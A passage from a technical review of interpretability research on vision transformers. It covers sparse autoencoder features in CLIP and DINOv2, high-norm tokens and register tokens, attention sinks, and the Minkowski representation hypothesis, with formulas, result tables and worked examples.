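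Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's final image vectors, which share a space with its text vectors. They could therefore apply the same autoencoder to images and captions, and they named its features by comparing their directions with CLIP's vectors for words. They verified more than 120 concepts this way, out of thousands of features. Because the text entered through CLIP's text encoder, the result is evidence that CLIP's image and text outputs share meaning. It does not show that a single image feature responds to both a concept and its name written inside a picture.

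### Local and global features

Of two features labeled "dog", one may need only a patch of fur while the other combines evidence from the whole animal. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) use the term "information scope" for how much of an image a feature relies on. They measure it by cropping the same image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. The overlapping patches contain identical pixels but have different positions and slightly different surroundings. A local feature should stay on the same content, while a feature that depends on the whole image may move to different content.

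Their contextual dependency score compares a feature's activation maps $M_{j,1}$ and $M_{j,2}$ in the two crops:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)}, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

The sum covers the five images that activate the feature most. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least total distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other, after scaling both maps to sum to 1. $D$ is the diagonal of the overlapping area. In ViT-B/16 that area is 13 patches wide, so $D$ is about 18.4. A feature that moves three patches in every image scores 3 / 18.4 = 0.16, and one that stays in place scores 0.

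Ro and colleagues trained autoencoders on patch tokens from the final layer of three CLIP models. Most features had low scores, but others formed separate peaks at higher scores, so the team divided the features into local and global groups. The global group contained 7,247 of 24,576 features in ViT-B/16, 4,881 of 32,768 in ViT-L/14, and 10,445 of 32,768 in the version of ViT-L/14 for larger images. Global features were especially active on a few patch tokens with unusually large norms.

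They then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes. The table gives accuracy for ImageNet classification and mean IoU for segmentation, in percent:

| Model | Task | Original | Local removed | Global removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Classification | 74.8 | 64.9 | 75.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Segmentation | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Classification | 80.8 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
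| ViT-L/14 | Segmentation | 26.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | Classification | 80.7 | 82.9 | 82.1 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | Segmentation | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |

Segmentation clearly depends on the local features, but removing them also takes away more of the dictionary, because the local group is two to six times as large as the global one. The results for classification are less clear. In the model for larger images, removing either group improved accuracy, perhaps because a linear probe handles each kind of information better on its own. DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3 have similar groups, so the division isn't unique to CLIP.

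A bright patch in a local feature's heatmap may contain the evidence for that feature, but in a global feature's heatmap it may only be where the network has stored information about the whole image. The score measures whether a feature is local or global only indirectly, so a feature that combined evidence from an entire dog but always appeared on the nose would count as local.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

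Even wide dictionaries leave a substantial part of the variance in CLIP's activations unexplained. Pach and colleagues used BatchTopK autoencoders with 20 active entries. After the final projection, a dictionary as wide as the activation vector explained 70.1 percent of the variance, and one 64 times as wide explained 79.1 percent. In layer 11, the same increase in width slightly lowered the figure, from 74.7 to 73.5 percent.

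Better reconstruction usually requires more active entries in the code. One of Zaigrajew and colleagues' nested autoencoders left only 0.7 percent of the variance unexplained, but 17 percent of its entries were active. Because its dictionary was eight times as wide as the original vector, the code had about 1.4 active entries for every number in that vector. An autoencoder trained to keep 64 entries left 17.2 percent of the variance unexplained, and replacing the original vectors with its reconstructions changed a linear classifier's answer for 7 percent of images.

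The variance that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct may contain noise, but it may also contain features that are too rare or too faint for the dictionary to include. Failing to find a San Francisco feature, for example, would not prove that CLIP lacks one. A second training run might find it, because dictionaries can differ between runs. Archetypal dictionaries are designed to reduce this problem by building each direction from real activations. Which dictionary is best can also depend on how interpretability is measured.

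*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP by amplifying the features already active on an image, but reports that this can lower accuracy when the autoencoder reconstructs new images poorly. Its method therefore measures the reconstruction error first and uses ordinary CLIP if the error is too high. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids a separate autoencoder by training CLIP itself to have a wide, sparse representation, and reports interpretable features for both images and text with competitive performance. This may be a good way to build a new model, but it doesn't explain the CLIP models already in use.

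## High-norm tokens and registers in vision transformers

The global features that Ro and colleagues found in CLIP were especially active on a few patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across the same kind of token in DINOv2 while looking at attention maps, which show how strongly the CLS token attends to each patch. DINOv2's maps had bright spots on empty background, while those of its predecessor, DINO, outlined objects cleanly.

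### Which tokens and which models

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, but 2.37 percent had a norm above 150, which would be about six of the 256 patches in a 224-by-224 image. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 and found high-norm tokens only in the three largest. The tokens tended to occur near the edges of the image, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

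Model size is only part of the cause. OpenCLIP and the label-trained DeiT-III had high-norm tokens even at the smaller "base" size. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found at least as many high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's base model as in a much larger version. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden pixels, had no such artifacts. Darcet and colleagues suspect this is because their training rewards only local predictions, not a summary of the whole image. But the original DINO does learn such a summary, so its clean maps need another explanation.

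Baxevanakis and colleagues also found bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2's "large" model where the output norms looked normal, and concluded that bright spots and high norms are separate symptoms. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) reports that the largest norms in this model drop in the last layer. A simpler explanation may therefore be that some tokens enter the last layer with large norms, attract attention there, and leave with smaller ones.

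### What the tokens lose and gain

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patch tokens. A probe identified a patch's position in the image for 41.7 percent of ordinary tokens but only 22.8 percent of high-norm ones. Probes also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens, with an error of 25.2 compared with 18.4 for ordinary tokens.

Classifying the whole image from one token gave the opposite result. These are the accuracies in percent:

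| Token given to the probe | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |
| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |

A patch of empty sky doesn't show which model of aircraft is in the picture. If a probe can predict the aircraft model from that patch's token, attention must have moved the information there from other patches.

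Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed both results in the largest DINOv2 model. As a control, they used the smallest DINOv2 model they tested, which has no real outliers. In that model, the 2 percent of tokens with the largest norms were hardly better for classification than the rest, with accuracies of 57.0 and 55.6 percent. The loss of local detail is less consistent across architectures. In OpenCLIP's base model, the probe predicted the exact position correctly slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from other tokens, although its average error was larger. In PVT, a transformer that reduces its grid of patches in stages, a probe correctly predicted the position of every high-norm token.

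Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The token for a patch of plain sky can be reused with little loss, because neighbouring patches contain nearly the same information.

### Training with registers

To give the network working space outside the image, Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the input, each with a learned starting value, and discarded them at the output. They trained new versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III this way, usually with four registers, which increased computation by less than 2 percent.

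The large norms moved from the patches to the registers, and a single register was enough to remove the visible spots. The register apparently took over the role of the high-norm patches. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a probe on that register identified 71.1 percent of aircraft, close to the 73.3 percent for high-norm patches in a matching model without registers.

Adding registers to DINOv2 raised its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3 to 84.8 percent and its mean IoU for segmentation from 46.6 to 47.9 percent. The gain was much larger for LOST, a method that locates objects without labels by comparing patches. On one standard photo dataset, the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent with DINOv2, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent. LOST used the value vectors of OpenCLIP's attention heads, and these had no visible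 spots even without registers.

Registers have since become common. DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2, has four, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated transformer design, includes registers with their own position encoding.

### The neurons that create the large norms

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of high-norm tokens inside models trained without registers. They measured the largest patch norm after every attention layer and MLP block, averaged over 1,000 images. The norms jumped after the layer 6 MLP block in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and after the layer 17 MLP block in the large DINOv2 model. Immediately afterwards, the CLS token's attention began to concentrate on a few patches.

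In OpenCLIP's layer 6, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the patch with the largest norm. Their activation maps matched the positions of all the high-norm tokens, not only the largest. Jiang and colleagues call such neurons register neurons and find them as follows:

1. Run $M$ images through the network and record the set $O_i$ of high-norm positions in each image $I_i$.
2. For every MLP neuron $n$ in the layers up to a chosen depth, average its activation $a_{\ell,n}$ over those positions and then over the images:

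$$s_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(I_i, p)$$

3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages: 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2.

These scores show only that the neurons are active where the large norms occur. To test whether the neurons cause the large norms, Jiang and colleagues took each register neuron's highest activation in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the CLS token's attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

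Applying the same procedure to random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on the direction that a register neuron writes to the residual stream. The register neurons they examined write unusually large values to a few particular coordinates.

Moving the norms also tests causally whether high-norm tokens lose local detail. Jiang and colleagues took about 1,000 photographs with misleading words written on objects, located the text with separate software, and moved the large norms onto those patches. The success rate of these typographic attacks fell from 50.5 to 7.5 percent. Painting over the text instead lowered it to 7.6 percent, so the large norms hid the words from CLIP about as well as removing their pixels did.

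### Registers without retraining

The same intervention can move the large norms out of the picture altogether. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, filled with zeros, and copied the register neurons' activations to it. This test-time register needs no training. The table compares it with trained registers in the large DINOv2 model:

| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
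|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation, mean IoU (%) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Objects located by LOST (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

The differences in the first three rows are small, and Meta trained the model with registers separately, so variation between training runs may explain some of them. The LOST result is much clearer, because the test-time register recovered 21.6 of the 24 points that separate the two trained models. This is strong evidence that the register neurons cause most of the problem.

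For OpenCLIP, LOST scores again hardly changed. The CLS token's attention maps outlined objects better, with mean IoU rising from 34.7 to 40.0 percent, although pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2 percent. Adding a test-time register to the image encoder of a LLaVA model made the language model's attention to the image easier to interpret and did not change its average score of 46.2 on eight benchmarks.

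### Storage or attention sink?

Language models also have tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) describes these attention sinks as tokens whose key acts as a constant bias and whose value is close to zero. A head can attend to a sink when it has no useful information to move.

Suppose an attention head detects dogs' ears, and in a picture without any, all 196 patches get a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each patch gets 1/196 of the attention and the head adds an average of irrelevant patches. If there is also a sink token with a score of 7, its exponential is about 1,097, so it gets 1,097 / (1,097 + 196) = 85 percent of the attention. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output shrinks by 85 percent.

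A large norm would make a token well suited to this. In an invented example, the patch tokens (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) both have length 3 and are perpendicular. If register neurons add 30 to the first coordinate, the tokens become (31, 2, 2) and (32, −2, 1), about ten times as long. After layer normalisation gives both the same length, say 1, their inner product is 0.99, so a head will compute almost the same key for both. The patches' original content is still there, but it is now a tiny part of what the head receives.

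Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that registers act as fixed biases that don't depend on the image. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, setting four huge activations to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, but setting them to their averages left it at 68.94 percent. Accuracy therefore depended on the activations being large, but not on their varying with the input. Sun and colleagues found similar activations in vision transformers and drew the same conclusion about registers.

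Jiang and colleagues' results for OpenCLIP support this. Setting the register neurons to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. They then gave every attention head one extra key and value, fixed at a test-time register's average key and value over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent, although no high-norm token remained and the added vectors carried no information about the current image.

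Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, ran a similar test on trained registers. They replaced the registers after every layer with zeros, averages, random noise of the right size, or the registers of other images. The table gives classification accuracy and mean IoU for segmentation, in percent, for small models:

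| Registers replaced with | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unchanged) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Averages | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Other images' registers | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Replacing the registers with zeros greatly reduced performance, but replacing them with registers from other images had almost no effect. Replacing the CLS token with its average reduced classification to chance, so the test can detect when a token holds content that a task needs. Base-size models showed the same pattern.

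This is strong evidence against the idea that these networks depend on retrieving stored information from their registers, at least for these tasks. It doesn't settle the question for the largest DINOv2 model, where Darcet and colleagues had their best evidence for storage, and other tasks might need that information.

The registers contain information about the image, so Sun and colleagues' description of them as fixed can't be completely right. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct pictures from the tokens of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Adding the registers to the full set of patches reduced the squared pixel error by about 3 percent. When they kept a picture's patches but took the registers from a recoloured copy, the reconstruction's average colour shifted towards the copy's. This fits with reports of sparse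 features, active mainly on registers, for lighting, blur and style. But Drexlin and colleagues trained their decoder to use the registers, so their results don't show that DINOv2's own later layers use them.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, assign more specific roles to these tokens. They conclude that registers encode objects and other high-level concepts, while high-norm patches encode texture and background. Their evidence is weak because they used the small DINOv2 model, which has no real high-norm outliers. Removing the five most active sparse features from its registers lowered the similarity of the network's representations by 48 percent, but removing the five least active lowered it by 47 percent. The damage therefore seems to come from disturbing the registers, regardless of what the removed features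 represent.

*DINOv3* (2025) compares remedies for high-norm patches in training a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding four registers removed them. A learned attention bias reduced their number but left some, although it should be enough if they are only attention sinks. Value gating, which scales what attention passes on, removed the clear outliers but raised patch norms in general. The bias may have been too simple a substitute for a sink, or high-norm patches may have some further use in a model of that size.

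## A dictionary of 32,000 features in DINOv2

Registers gave DINOv2 cleaner patch tokens, but what those tokens represent still had to be explained. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and used its dictionary to find which features three common tasks rely on. The dictionary's geometry made them doubt that features are simply directions.

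### Making the dictionary stable

Fel and colleagues used the base-size DINOv2 with four registers. It turns a picture into 261 tokens of 768 numbers each: 256 patches in a 16-by-16 grid, the CLS token and the four registers. Their dictionary has 32,000 entries, about eight of which are active for each token, and explains more than 88 percent of the variance. Anyone can browse the entries in an online tool called DinoVision.

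*Archetypal SAE* (2025), an earlier paper from some of the same researchers, reports that minor changes to the training data can significantly change the dictionary that an ordinary sparse autoencoder learns. Older methods of dictionary learning were more stable but reconstructed the data less well. If an entry disappears after retraining on slightly different images, it is hard to argue that the entry describes the network.

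The paper's remedy is to require every entry to lie in the convex hull of real activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose every token has the form (1, t), with t between 0 and 1. The entries (1, 0) and (1, 1) can reconstruct all of these tokens. For example, (1, 0.3) is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 1). But (1, 0) and (0, 1) would also work, as would (1, 0) and (−1, 2), so an ordinary autoencoder could settle on any of these pairs. The convex hull here is the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Only the first pair lies on it, so the requirement rules out the other two.

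The 1.4 million training images give about 365 million tokens, too many to average over directly. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped the tokens into 128,000 clusters and built the entries from the cluster centres:

$$\min_{Z,\,S} \|A - ZD\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad D = SC, \quad Z \geq 0$$

Here $A$ contains the tokens, $Z$ their sparse codes and $C$ the cluster centres. The weights in each row of $S$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so each entry in $D$ is a weighted average of centres.

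The constraint makes dictionaries more repeatable, but a repeatable entry can still be wrong. In the example, the network might store a constant feature, (1, 0), and add varying amounts of a second feature, (0, 1). No token contains the second feature alone, so the constraint would exclude that feature from the dictionary even though the network uses it.

### Calculating which features a task uses

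Researchers usually apply DINOv2 to a task by training a linear probe on its frozen tokens. If the probe has weights $W$, its outputs are $Y = AW^T$. Replacing $A$ with its reconstruction, $ZD$, gives

$$Y = ZDW^T.$$

The matrix $DW^T$ contains the inner product of each dictionary entry with the probe's weight vector for each output. Multiplying an entry's average activation by one of these inner products gives the entry's average contribution to that output. The product $\mathbb{E}(Z)\,DW^T$ sums these contributions over all entries, and an entry's importance to an output is its term in that sum.

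Suppose that a probe for "rabbit" uses three entries:

| Entry | Average activation | Inner product with "rabbit" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit's body | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Area around the rabbit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Water | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The three terms add up to 0.9, which is the probe's average score for "rabbit", apart from any constant and the reconstruction error. For a linear probe, several standard ways of assigning credit give the same result.

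However, the average favours entries that are active on many tokens. The second entry in the table is almost as important as the first, although its inner product is only a third as large. An entry that is equally active in every image could also score highly, though it cannot help tell images apart.

Fel and colleagues calculated how important the dictionary's entries were for ImageNet classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Classification used a wide range of entries, while the other tasks used smaller groups, often with little overlap between tasks. They think classification probably uses a wider range because it has many outputs.

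The 100 most important entries for each task were also more similar to one another than randomly chosen entries. Fel and colleagues suggest that each task uses its own low-dimensional part of the activation space, but some of this similarity comes from how the entries were chosen. If two otherwise unrelated entries each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the same probe direction, their expected similarity to each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A better control would be entries chosen in the same way for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

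### "Elsewhere" features

For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important entries is active on the object. Another is active almost everywhere except on the object, but only in pictures that contain the object. Fel and colleagues call this second kind an "Elsewhere" feature. For rabbits, foxes and cats, the "Elsewhere" feature was among the three most important entries.

A heatmap of such a feature highlights grass or sky, so it looks like a background detector. To find out what the feature depends on, the team used RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and measures how the output changes. The score of pixel $i$ is

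$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big],$$

where $x$ is the picture, $m$ is a random mask and $f$ is the feature's activation. The score is therefore the average activation over the masks that leave pixel $i$ visible. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 4 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it isn't, and that each mask independently hides the rabbit and any piece of grass half the time. The rabbit's pixels score 4 and the grass scores 2. The RISE map is then brightest on the rabbit, even if the feature is active only on the grass.

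In tests with 8,000 masked versions of each picture, the object was consistently the most important region. Ro and colleagues had warned that a global feature in CLIP may be active far from the part of the image it depends on, and "Elsewhere" features are a clear example of this in DINOv2.

The meaning of these features is less certain. Fel and colleagues read them as a learned negation, meaning that the patch is not the object but the object is present. In the conference version, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) also mention a simpler reading, in which the network spreads evidence for the object over the rest of the picture. Attention can do this by copying information from the rabbit's patches to the grass. The masking test can't distinguish between the two readings, because under both the feature should disappear when the rabbit does.

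Negation would explain why the "Elsewhere" feature is inactive on the rabbit itself, but so might the autoencoder's limit on active entries. A rabbit patch may need entries for fur, an ear and an eye, which could leave no room for a weaker entry meaning "there is a rabbit in this picture". One could check this by taking the inner product of the rabbit's tokens with the "Elsewhere" direction, without applying the limit. A high value would suggest that the rabbit's tokens also contain this information and that the autoencoder leaves it out.

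Until someone runs such a test, spread-out evidence is the safer description. The probe averages over all the patches, so evidence on the grass can contribute to its output without negation. Fel and colleagues suggest that this arrangement could also help when something hides part of the object, but they did not test this.

### Borders and depth

For segmentation, the team used ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. The 50 entries most important for this task were all active along the edges of objects, such as an animal's ears, the side of a tower or the spines of a sea urchin. They also formed a tight cluster in the dictionary.

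The conference version's abstract concludes that segmentation relies exclusively on boundary detectors, but a list of 50 entries isn't enough to support that claim. The probe also has to label patches in the middle of a wall, and their distance from an edge doesn't distinguish a wall from a floor. The entries for particular materials and objects may rank lower because each matters for only a few labels. Removing the border entries and measuring the errors separately at edges and inside objects would show how much the probe depends on those entries.

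DINOv2 never received depth measurements in training, but a linear probe can estimate depth from its tokens fairly well. To find out how, Fel and colleagues took the 100 entries most important for depth and altered pictures in five ways. They applied a local median blur to suppress shadows, a general blur to remove detail, a high-pass filter to emphasise geometric patterns, an edge enhancement to keep contours, and a warp to distort perspective. The entries fell into three groups according to which changes affected them:

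| Group | Most sensitive to | Apparent cue |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Warping, high-pass filter | Lines that converge with distance |
| Shadows | Median blur | Soft shading and cast shadows |
| Changes in detail | General blur, median blur | Boundaries between sharp and smooth areas |

The third group resembles the high-low frequency detectors that Olah's team found in InceptionV1. In research on human and animal vision, all three are well-known cues for judging depth with one eye.

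The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in a blog post about the work that most of the depth entries responded to a mixture of cues. The filters are also imprecise. A median blur removes fine texture as well as shadows, so an entry affected by the blur isn't necessarily a shadow detector. Computer-generated scenes would give a cleaner test because an experimenter could move only a shadow, much as the curve researchers varied one property of a drawing at a time.

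### Features for particular tokens

An entry's footprint is its average activation at each of the 261 token positions. Fel and colleagues summarised each footprint by its entropy, which is low when the activity is concentrated on a few positions. The entropy is ln 261 = 5.56 for an entry that is equally active at every position, ln 4 = 1.39 for one that is equally active on the four registers and inactive elsewhere, and 0 for one that is active at a single position.

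Most entries had high entropy, so they weren't tied to a position. Only one was active exclusively on the CLS token. It was active in every image and seems to label the token. Hundreds of entries were active only on registers, and the ones the team examined responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and wide-angle lens distortion.

Registers make up 4 of the 261 tokens, and an even division of the 32,000 entries would give them about 490, so a few hundred register entries is roughly what one would expect, though Fel and colleagues found the number surprising. The CLS token's share would be about 120, so its single entry is more unusual. Perhaps the CLS token mostly reuses features that also appear on patches, which would make sense for a token that summarises the image. The register entries show what information the registers contain, but Parodi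 and colleagues' swaps suggest that classification and segmentation barely depend on it.

Three other entries were weakly active across the whole dataset. They encode whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. These entries are exceptions, because a sparse code is supposed to use each entry rarely.

The team also trained linear classifiers to predict a token's exact position at each layer. Their accuracy was almost perfect up to layer 8, then collapsed. Over the same layers, the directions that encode position shrank from a high-dimensional set to roughly a plane. The early layers therefore seem to give each square its own code, while the last layers keep something closer to a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. With only two coordinates, neighbouring squares have nearly the same code, so a linear classifier can no longer separate all 256.

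### How the directions are arranged

Under the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis, the dictionary's directions should be nearly orthogonal. Fel and colleagues compared their dictionary with random vectors and with an approximate Grassmannian frame, an arrangement that makes the largest overlap between any two vectors as small as possible. In their frame of 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap was 0.066.

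Training started from random directions and moved the dictionary away from this ideal. Most pairs of entries were still close to orthogonal, but more pairs overlapped strongly than in a random dictionary. The entries were also concentrated in some parts of the space and sparse in others. They did not align with single coordinates, which is expected in a residual stream without a privileged basis.

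Some of the overlap may come from the method, because minimising squared error encourages an autoencoder to place more entries where the activations vary most. The convex hull constraint probably adds to this, because averages of similar tokens are also similar. Prieto and colleagues' point about correlated features offers another explanation, since features that tend to appear together don't have to be as close to orthogonal. Overlap is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but not against linear directions in general.

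A small number of pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Their meanings were often opposite too:

- vertical and horizontal lines
- a white shirt and a black shirt
- a person on the left and a person on the right

These pairs count as large overlaps, but they fit a linear account quite easily. The code can't contain negative numbers, so the autoencoder needs two entries for one axis that runs from black to white. The pairs still matter in practice, because a search for related features by cosine similarity would rank black shirts as far as possible from white ones.

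Features that often appear together are only weakly likely to have similar directions. Fel and colleagues compared how often each pair of entries was active together, $Z^TZ$, with the similarity of their directions, $DD^T$. The correlation was 0.28, so one measure accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in the other. Even that may overstate the connection, since they note that reconstructing activations linearly can produce a positive correlation by itself.

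### The Minkowski hypothesis

Fel and colleagues then looked at the tokens without a dictionary. Within a single image, a few principal components explained most of the variation among the patches, whose values changed smoothly across each object. This pattern remained after they removed the directions that encode position. They suspected that tokens are mixtures of a few landmarks, which they call archetypes.

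Their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis divides the archetypes into groups, such as kinds of animal, colours and textures. A token takes a weighted average within each group that applies to it, then adds the averages together. In symbols,

$$x = \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j a_j, \qquad z_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1 \text{ for each } i \in G,$$

where $T_i$ is a group of archetypes $a_j$, and $G$ is the small set of groups in use. The weighted averages within a group fill a convex shape. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, which provides the name. The hypothesis borrows from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who describes concepts as convex regions: if two objects belong to a category, so does anything on a straight line between them.

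Attention produces sums of this kind, because each head takes a weighted average of value vectors. If head $h$ gives token $i$ the weight $\alpha_{h,i}$ and the value $v_{h,i}$, and $W_h$ is the head's output matrix, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\, W_h v_{h,i}$$

Multiplying a weighted average of vectors by a matrix gives the same weighted average of the transformed vectors. Each head's output therefore lies in the convex hull of its transformed values, and the layer's output lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls.

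Suppose there are two heads with two values each, and the matrices have already been applied. The first head mixes "fox", (0, 0), and "rabbit", (4, 0), and the second mixes "white", (0, 0), and "brown", (0, 2). If the first gives "rabbit" a weight of 0.75, its output is (3, 0). If the second gives "brown" a weight of 0.5, its output is (0, 1), and the two outputs sum to (3, 1). The first head can produce any point from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and the second any point from (0, 0) to (0, 2), so their sums fill a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. No attention weights can produce (6, 1), because it lies outside the rectangle. If "rabbit" were an ordinary linear feature with direction (1, 0), the hypothesis would allow it a strength of 6.

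The derivation is correct for one attention layer and one image, but the hypothesis is broader. It requires archetypes shared by many images, while in a real network the value vectors, and therefore the hulls, change with every image. The residual stream also contains the outputs of MLP blocks and earlier layers. Layer normalisation preserves weighted averages only if its scale is fixed, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge.

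They also prove that the outputs fill the whole Minkowski sum if each head can produce any pattern of attention. A head in this model can't, because it compares 64-dimensional queries with 261 keys and so can't set all 261 attention scores independently. For DINOv2, the proof therefore establishes only that the outputs lie inside the sum.

### Does the evidence favour mixtures over directions?

Fel and colleagues present three observations in support of the hypothesis, which they describe as preliminary. In the first, they moved in a straight line from one token to another and found that the points in between quickly stopped resembling real tokens. A path that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to the data, but such a path passes through real tokens by construction. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex, so if tokens filled one, the straight line would stay inside it. The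 result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups of archetypes, which leaves gaps between the shapes. Sparse linear features would also leave gaps, because if two tokens each have eight active features and share none, the point halfway between them needs sixteen.

For the second observation, the team used archetypal analysis, which describes every token as a weighted average of archetypes that are themselves averages of real tokens. About ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. But this comparison favors archetypal analysis, because the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. The result shows that the tokens of a single image vary in only a few ways, as the principal components had already suggested. A fairer comparison would be with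 nine principal components fitted to the same image, because ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions. The principal components can never have a larger squared error, but if the archetypes did nearly as well, that would support the convex part of the hypothesis. Even then, the test would cover only a single group of archetypes and not a sum of several.

The third observation is that archetypes fall into groups that tend to be active together. The conference version adds this property to the definition of the hypothesis. Linear features would also form such groups if they represented things that occur together, like fur and ears. The autoencoder's entries showed no clear groups like these.

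None of the three observations therefore distinguishes mixtures from sparse linear directions. Fel and colleagues call their hypothesis a refinement of the linear one, don't claim to have contradicted it, and limit their conclusions to this model, dictionary and set of tasks.

Other predictions could better distinguish the two accounts. Within a group, the weights must add up to 1, so raising the weight on "rabbit" lowers the weight on "fox" or another member, while independent directions could rise together. The hypothesis also predicts that the groups of archetypes correspond to attention heads, which researchers can inspect directly.

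Steering is a more practical test. In the example, moving the token (3, 1) by 1 in the "rabbit" direction takes it to the edge of the rectangle, and moving it further takes it outside. If archetypes are real, steering should work best when it moves a token to an archetype and no further. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why stronger steering often stops helping or makes results worse. However, a linear account can also explain this, because later layers have never received activations that large. The results would favour archetypes only if the best stopping point matched the archetype's location, measured beforehand.

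If the hypothesis is right, no method can recover the groups from one layer's activations alone. The rectangle in the example could come from two heads, one covering a width of 4 and the other a height of 2, or from three heads covering widths of 1 and 3 and a height of 2. Researchers would also need the attention weights or the separate outputs of the heads, like those that Gandelsman and colleagues extracted from CLIP.

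In the later paper *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun split activations into subspaces with several dimensions instead of single directions. They report that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multidimensional. This supports the suspicion that one direction per feature is too simple, but it doesn't confirm the Minkowski hypothesis, because a subspace has no corners and sets no limit on how strong a feature can be.

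## Testing whether sparse features are interpretable

A name based on a sparse feature's top images is only a guess about how the feature behaves on other images. If a feature detects water, someone who knows its name should be able to predict where it will be active in new pictures. People could make similar predictions for InceptionV1's neurons when choosing between two photographs with extreme activations, but a dictionary with thousands of features needs an automatic test, ideally one that includes weaker activations.

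### Predicting activations from a description

The autointerpretability score, which researchers developed for language models, is such a test. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a network's patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
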